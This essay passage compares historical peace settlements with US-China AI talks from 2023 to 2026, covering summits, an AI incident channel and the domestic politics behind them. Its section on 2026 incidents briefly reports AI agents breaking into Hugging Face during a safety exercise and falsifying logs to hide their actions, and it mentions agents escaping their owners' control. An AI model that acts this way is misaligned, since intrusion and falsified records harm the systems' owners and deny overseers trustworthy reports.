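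The terms imposed on Germany in 1919 were severe, but much less so than those Japan had to accept in 1945. The victors had not occupied Berlin, and Germany remained the largest economy in continental Europe. Woodrow Wilson wanted to bind the United States to the settlement through the League of Nations, as Ikenberry would recommend. The Senate refused to approve the treaty, and an American and British promise to defend France lapsed with it.

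The German settlement collapsed after its terms had been eased. The last occupying troops had left and reparations had effectively ended before Hitler took power. In March 1936 he sent soldiers into the Rhineland, where the treaty banned them, and France and Britain did not resist. Germans resented the treaty's harsh terms, and weak enforcement allowed Hitler to act on that resentment.

The two problems were connected. By 1936 many people in Britain thought Germany was right to resent the treaty, and they did not want to fight over German troops on German soil. France had occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to collect reparations, at great cost and against British advice, and was reluctant to act alone again. If a winner demands terms that its own public thinks are unfair, there may be nobody willing to enforce them.

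Japan accepted by far the harshest terms of the three, and its settlement has lasted longest. E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* groups Japan with Germany and Italy as defeated enemies that became peaceful and prosperous democracies after 1945. The United States had the means to enforce its terms and never fully withdrew its forces. But it gave Japan protection and a market for its exports, which made obeying more attractive than resisting. Fear of the Soviet Union and China gave Japanese governments another reason to stay close to Washington.

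These cases weaken the simple claim that harsh terms lead to war. They can't show whether force or generosity did more to keep the peace, because the United States used both in Japan and the victors used too little of either in Germany.

### When power shifts after signing

A settlement is hardest to maintain when the loser recovers its strength. Fortna found that the risk of renewed war roughly doubled when two countries' relative strength changed, as we would expect from Powell's theory of bargaining. But the war may have caused the change in strength, rather than the other way around. Pakistan's measured strength, for example, fell sharply in 1971 because it lost a war that year and split in two. When Fortna used earlier changes in strength instead, they did not raise the risk of war.

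Germany and Japan grew much stronger after their defeats. By the late 1960s Japan had the second-largest economy in the non-communist world, but it made no attempt to recover its empire. A recovering country's actions therefore depend on what its government wants and how well the country does under the existing terms, as well as on its strength.

Negotiators can prepare for a shift in power by agreeing to revise the terms later. A rising state that would break a fixed even split may keep an agreement that lets it claim a larger share as it grows stronger. The other state will still sign if it expects its smaller share to be worth more than fighting now.

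Under Powell's rule, the deal still fails if the shift in power is larger than the surplus, because the declining state then does better by fighting immediately. A renegotiation clause therefore helps with moderate shifts but can't protect a country that expects to fall far behind.

Countries must also be able to use the clause. Article 19 of the League of Nations Covenant allowed the Assembly only to advise members to reconsider treaties that no longer suited conditions. The Assembly's unanimity rule let countries that benefited from a treaty block even this advice. Bolivia and China tried to use the article in the 1920s without success.

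Germany won most of its concessions outside the League, often too late to help the governments that had asked for them. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who had made ending reparations a central aim, lost office in May 1932, about six weeks before the victors agreed to give them up.

The United States and Japan did better. Their first security treaty, in 1951, let American forces put down unrest inside Japan but did not oblige the United States to defend it. In 1960 they replaced it with a treaty that removed the provision on unrest and committed the United States to defend Japan. Either country could leave after ten years by giving a year's notice, but neither has. The United States needed bases in Japan, so Japan had bargaining power even though it was much weaker.

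An agreement can also start with a trial period. Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to explain why governments might want one. In 1968 nobody knew how the treaty would distribute benefits and burdens, and countries such as West Germany and Italy opposed a permanent commitment. The negotiators settled on a 25-year term, followed by a conference to decide whether to continue the treaty. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

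A review date tends to help the side that is gaining strength as it approaches, whether that side wants a fairer agreement or none at all. Intelsat's weaker members were catching up with the United States, which helped them hold it to its promise to renegotiate. Japan was also gaining strength under the naval ratios of 1922, and it left at the first opportunity.

### An AI lead and an undefeated rival

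If the United States gained a large lead in AI without a war, China would still have its government, army and nuclear weapons, so the findings about occupation and imposed regime change would not apply. The United States could not write China's constitution or station troops there, and a Chinese government that felt humiliated by an AI agreement would still be in power and able to work against it.

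Many findings about decisive victory would not apply either. Until an AI lead became a decisive strategic advantage, each country could still do the other great harm, so the two would be more like Fortna's belligerents after a war that ended in a tie. If China also thought its survival was at stake, a second condition associated with short-lived peace would be present. The comparison is loose, because Fortna's figures are for countries that had just fought each other.

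Quackenbush and Venteicher's evidence is somewhat closer to the AI case, since their disputes include threats that never led to fighting. A lead-first strategy would put China in roughly the position of a government that gives in to a threat without losing a war. But many of those disputes were over things like border incidents and seized fishing boats. A country may accept dictated terms on a small matter because it isn't worth a war, but refuse them when its future as a great power is at stake.

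Russia after 1991 may be the best warning that a country which accepts a settlement while weak may not keep to it once it recovers. The Soviet Union lost the Cold War and collapsed, but Russia kept its nuclear arsenal and nobody occupied it. It accepted a much weaker position in Europe while it was poor. After its economy and army had recovered, it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Scholars disagree about how far Western policy contributed to these attacks.

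The findings about the design of agreements are easier to apply to AI, because two countries can benefit from precise terms or a joint commission for complaints without having fought a war. The ABM Treaty created such a commission, where American and Soviet officials could raise suspected violations in private. Fortna thinks many of her measures should also work before a war, though she expects governments to be less willing to accept them then.

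Demilitarised zones work partly by making a surprise attack harder. An AI agreement could do something similar by requiring steps that would take a country months to undo, such as removing the fast connections between chips that large training runs need. The other country would then have time to respond. Outside guarantees would be much harder to copy, because no third country is strong enough to punish both the United States and China. Other governments could press the two to sign, but research on outside pressure suggests that diplomacy alone would not make the agreement last.

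Ikenberry's advice would also be hard to put into practice. After 1945 the United States bound itself to its allies and to the enemies it had defeated and occupied, but it did not build a shared order with the Soviet Union, its one undefeated rival. To reassure China in the same way, a country leading in AI would have to accept limits that it could not remove alone, such as switches that let each country shut down the other's data centres. A government with a large lead would see little need for such limits.

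## US-China talks on AI and public attention, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Over the next three years both governments affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither agreed to limit the AI it builds. These talks are the closest the two main rivals have come to early bargaining, but the two countries have exchanged almost no concessions.

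One likely reason is low political salience, meaning that voters and leaders care little about the issue compared with others. A series of AI incidents in 2026 drew more attention to it, providing a rough test of whether attention leads to stronger agreements.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called them "constructive", according to China Daily, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their industry.

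The two governments wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, like its climate talks with the United States. Beijing has suspended such talks before, halting the climate talks in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

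Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. They gave up little by affirming it, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision, and they did not agree on a way to verify compliance.

The Lima statement also left both countries free to use AI in the systems that warn of an attack or help plan a response. A human who controls the final decision could still act on a false warning from an AI system. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications "unrealistic" and wants the two countries to look for red lines both could accept.

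Official talks on AI then stopped for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable given how quickly the technology was advancing.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and announced mostly commercial results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports and a new Board of Trade, but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent had told reporters that the two leaders had discussed AI. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed his remarks and said that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Malay Mail (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) report.

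The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the session in one sentence. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that it was the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

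Trade officials had therefore taken over from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva. That makes it easier to combine AI with chips or tariffs in one bargain, but it also means that trade disputes could disrupt the AI talks. Finance officials will also need technical help to discuss how an AI system escaped its owner's control.

Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical texts, which establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026". Both texts call that exchange the next one, so reports that called it the inaugural session, such as Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, overlooked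 the meeting in New York.

The two governments also disagreed over what to call the technology. According to a Chinese-language summary of the American fact sheet in Lianhe Zaobao's *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (2026), both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China kept writing "AI" and that its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

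The September texts are much more specific about trade than about AI. China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years, and each country promised lower tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods. The governments did not define what counts as an incident for the AI channel, name the offices responsible or set a date for opening it.

Those details will determine whether the channel is useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious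 physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, summarised in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI. Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

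Bessent gave a more definite account the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne carried a Reuters report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his claim and Xinhua's version, in which Xi speaks of human control in general and does not mention military decisions.

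Bessent's two phrases would have very different effects. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule that covered any military decision might forbid this, whereas a rule about major operations would not affect most autonomous weapons. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Until China confirms it, the understanding is weaker evidence of a commitment than the Lima statement, which both governments published.

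That day, Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

| Meeting | What both governments published | What one side or one official reported | What remained open |
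|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks took place and were constructive | Each side's complaints about the other | Any further meeting |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | | Verification; AI in warning and planning |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No matching text on AI | China's foreign ministry and Bessent: the leaders discussed AI; the ministry announced a dialogue | Topics, officials and dates |
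| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | White House: both leaders adopted the term "super intelligence" | Definition of an incident; staff; opening date |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No matching text on military AI | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions; Trump: joint guardrails | Meaning of "major"; monitoring; everything about the guardrails |

By early December neither government appeared to have announced a second session of the AI dialogue. Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump, so the two sides may have discussed AI there without calling it a session. Trade talks had a clearer schedule, with the Board of Trade meeting by video on 13 November and its farm working group meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

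Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had stripped down the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for that meeting. Tariffs are the main issue left over from Shenzhen, since the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. AI may come up, but neither government has announced an AI agreement for the leaders to sign.

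### Concern that wins few votes

Many Americans were worried about AI well before 2026. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share who felt more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if those rules slowed development.

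But few Americans treated AI as a priority. Gallup also regularly asks people to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list. Through 2025, no more than about 1 percent named AI or advancing technology. Far more named the economy, immigration or the government. AI's rank hardly changed, even though concern about it rose sharply after 2021. These surveys were conducted before the incidents of 2026, so they don't measure how much those incidents changed voters' priorities.

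A president who wants votes cares about how many people would change theirs over an issue. A costly agreement helps at the next election only if

F × s > O × r

where F and O are the numbers of voters for and against it, and s and r are the shares of each group who would switch their vote because of it. Take 100 voters, of whom 70 favour limits on AI and 10 oppose them (figures invented for illustration). If 2 percent of the supporters and 25 percent of the opponents would switch, the president gains 1.4 votes and loses 2.5. Limits are seven times as popular as unpopular and still cost votes. If the share of supporters who would switch rose to 4 percent, the president would gain 2.8 votes and come out slightly ahead, although nobody had changed their opinion of AI.

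Limits on AI are particularly prone to this problem because their costs come before their benefits. Companies would lose sales and investors would lose money within months, and they would know whom to blame. The limits might prevent a disaster, perhaps under a later president, but voters rarely reward a leader for a disaster that never happened.

The businesses likely to lose from a treaty are also well organised. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Both groups mainly fight over domestic regulation, but a treaty that capped training would threaten the same businesses. Chip companies also have a direct interest in exports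 to China, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured.

A farm deal offers leaders much more political benefit than an AI agreement, because farmers know whether China is buying soybeans, while almost nobody would notice whether an AI incident channel had opened. George Chen, a consultant who attended the business summit in Shenzhen, told Ng that agriculture was an easier subject than AI or chips (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). He thought a farm deal could also help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections, particularly in agricultural states.

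AI became an issue for voters in the 2026 midterms because of the data centres being built near their homes. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres, which have drawn complaints about noise and pollution. This opposition puts political pressure on AI companies, but it doesn't amount to support for an agreement with China, since a resident who dislikes the noise may be satisfied if the company builds somewhere else. Trump addressed the complaints without slowing AI down, by advising communities to demand payment and saying he would not let companies build data centres abroad.

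### Opinion and official concern in China

The Chinese public seems far more favourable to AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the population, and some people may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and Xi is under little visible pressure from the public to slow AI down.

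Xi needs that pressure less than an elected president would, because he doesn't face competitive elections. The opinions of officials and experts probably matter more. He has repeatedly said that AI must remain under human control, including beside Trump at the White House in September. A People's Daily commentary called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, according to Tian's *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

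Even Chinese experts who take the dangers seriously ask for modest steps. One Tsinghua researcher, whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina, worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. She calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and prefers joint exercises, exchanges on safety tests and a communication channel for incidents. The September agreement included part of what she wanted.

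Official concern has not led Beijing to offer major concessions either. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser American chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. A promise to keep AI under human control does not require China to train smaller models. China has also used its support for cooperation to win influence. In July it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, which Trump rejects. China can therefore look responsible by proposing rules it doesn't expect Washington to accept.

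### Whether the incidents changed the outcome

In July 2026 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Reuters, as cited by VOA, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) links to six more incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour that OpenAI had disclosed by 26 September. By then employees of AI companies had also published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

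A letter of this kind can influence AI companies because they compete for a few thousand top researchers and can't easily ignore them. But researchers can pressure their employers far more easily than they can pressure a president, and no American employer can slow down a Chinese one.

On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, raised the matter at the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's promises, followed by a global alert system. Altman asked for rapid shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

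Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, so these events can't explain why it exists. They better explain the incident channel, which none of the official statements from May mentioned and which Bessent was proposing by September. He later said future talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control, which suggests the summer's events had influenced the agenda. But Chinese and American experts had long recommended hotlines, so the two governments might have chosen one anyway.

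Public attention did not produce more demanding commitments. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that weeks before the September summit, Trump urged American companies not to slow down, so that the country would stay ahead of China. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation.

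Trump could accept a channel between the two governments and reject everything else Amodei had asked for without much inconsistency, because a channel creates no global regulator and doesn't limit what American companies may build. The incidents increased the appeal of an agreement that required few concessions, but major concessions were still politically risky.

Trump's November remark about joint guardrails may signal a larger change. KJZZ notes that it came as he faced trouble over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Problems that people experience directly may move a president more than warnings about future systems. Only a published commitment, however, would show that his policy had changed.

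### Attention as a reason to race

People who agree that AI is dangerous can reach opposite conclusions about how to deal with rivals. Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, every incident involving Chinese AI strengthens the case for racing. Incidents involving American AI can do the same, because they show how powerful a rival's agents might become.

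The Hugging Face attack also supported arguments unrelated to slowing down. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. He concluded that open models make everyone safer and that concentrated control of AI is the bigger risk. Amodei and Altman, whose companies sell closed models, took the incidents as support for more testing and a coordinated pace. Each of the three found support for a policy that suited his business.

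Compromise with China can look like weakness when the public is paying attention, especially to spying. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy. Lutnick and Trump then faced criticism for their own ties to Huang. Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to chips days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told NDTV that the scandal could still cause a major escalation.

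A scandal like that makes it politically harder for Washington to relax chip controls, the main concession it could offer in return for limits on AI. More public attention to AI can therefore leave a president with less to trade. Attention could still help the talks if voters fear an accident that neither country wants, because they would then have a reason to support joint precautions. If they mainly fear Chinese AI, they have a reason to support a larger American lead instead.

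The channel could help with one part of this problem. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital by accident, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. A prompt, detailed warning might prevent retaliation, but only if China believed it, and a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also have reason to call it an accident. Technical records that China could examine would make the explanation more convincing, though they might reveal how the system worked.

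### What modest talks can achieve in a close race

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation.

This describes the talks so far well, but it doesn't show that a larger lead would help. If China behaves as the Soviet Union did before SALT, it might become easier to deal with as the gap closes. Advocates of leading first expect China to become easier to deal with once it gives up hope of closing the gap. McGuire's argument is compatible with either outcome.

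Other experts think small steps can lead to larger ones. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could provide a foundation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". McGuire agrees that dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence, but he and the others disagree about what the talks can lead to.

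The Cold War gives the hopeful view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, though both kept testing underground. In 1971, eight months before SALT I, they agreed to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents. But the hotline probably did not cause the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and many voters worried about radioactive fallout in milk, so shared fear could explain both the hotline and the ban.

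The record of US-China channels is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. A phone line is of little use if one government considers answering it optional. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

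That problem will get worse as the reports become more informative. A bare notice that an AI agent has escaped reveals little, but a full account might show what the agent can do and how it defeated its safeguards, and a close rival could use both. Inspections create the same conflict between openness and security, so the channel would let the two governments practise handling it with much less at stake than in a treaty that limits training.

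Talks build that kind of capacity only if officials do the work between summits. Each government could name the people who would send and receive warnings and, without waiting for the other, require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments could then test the arrangement with a simulated incident, as some Chinese experts suggest. None of this would require either country to slow down, so a close race is not a good reason to delay. If the channel still has no staff or rules after several more summits, it will more likely be because neither leader saw much to gain from finishing it than because the race was close.
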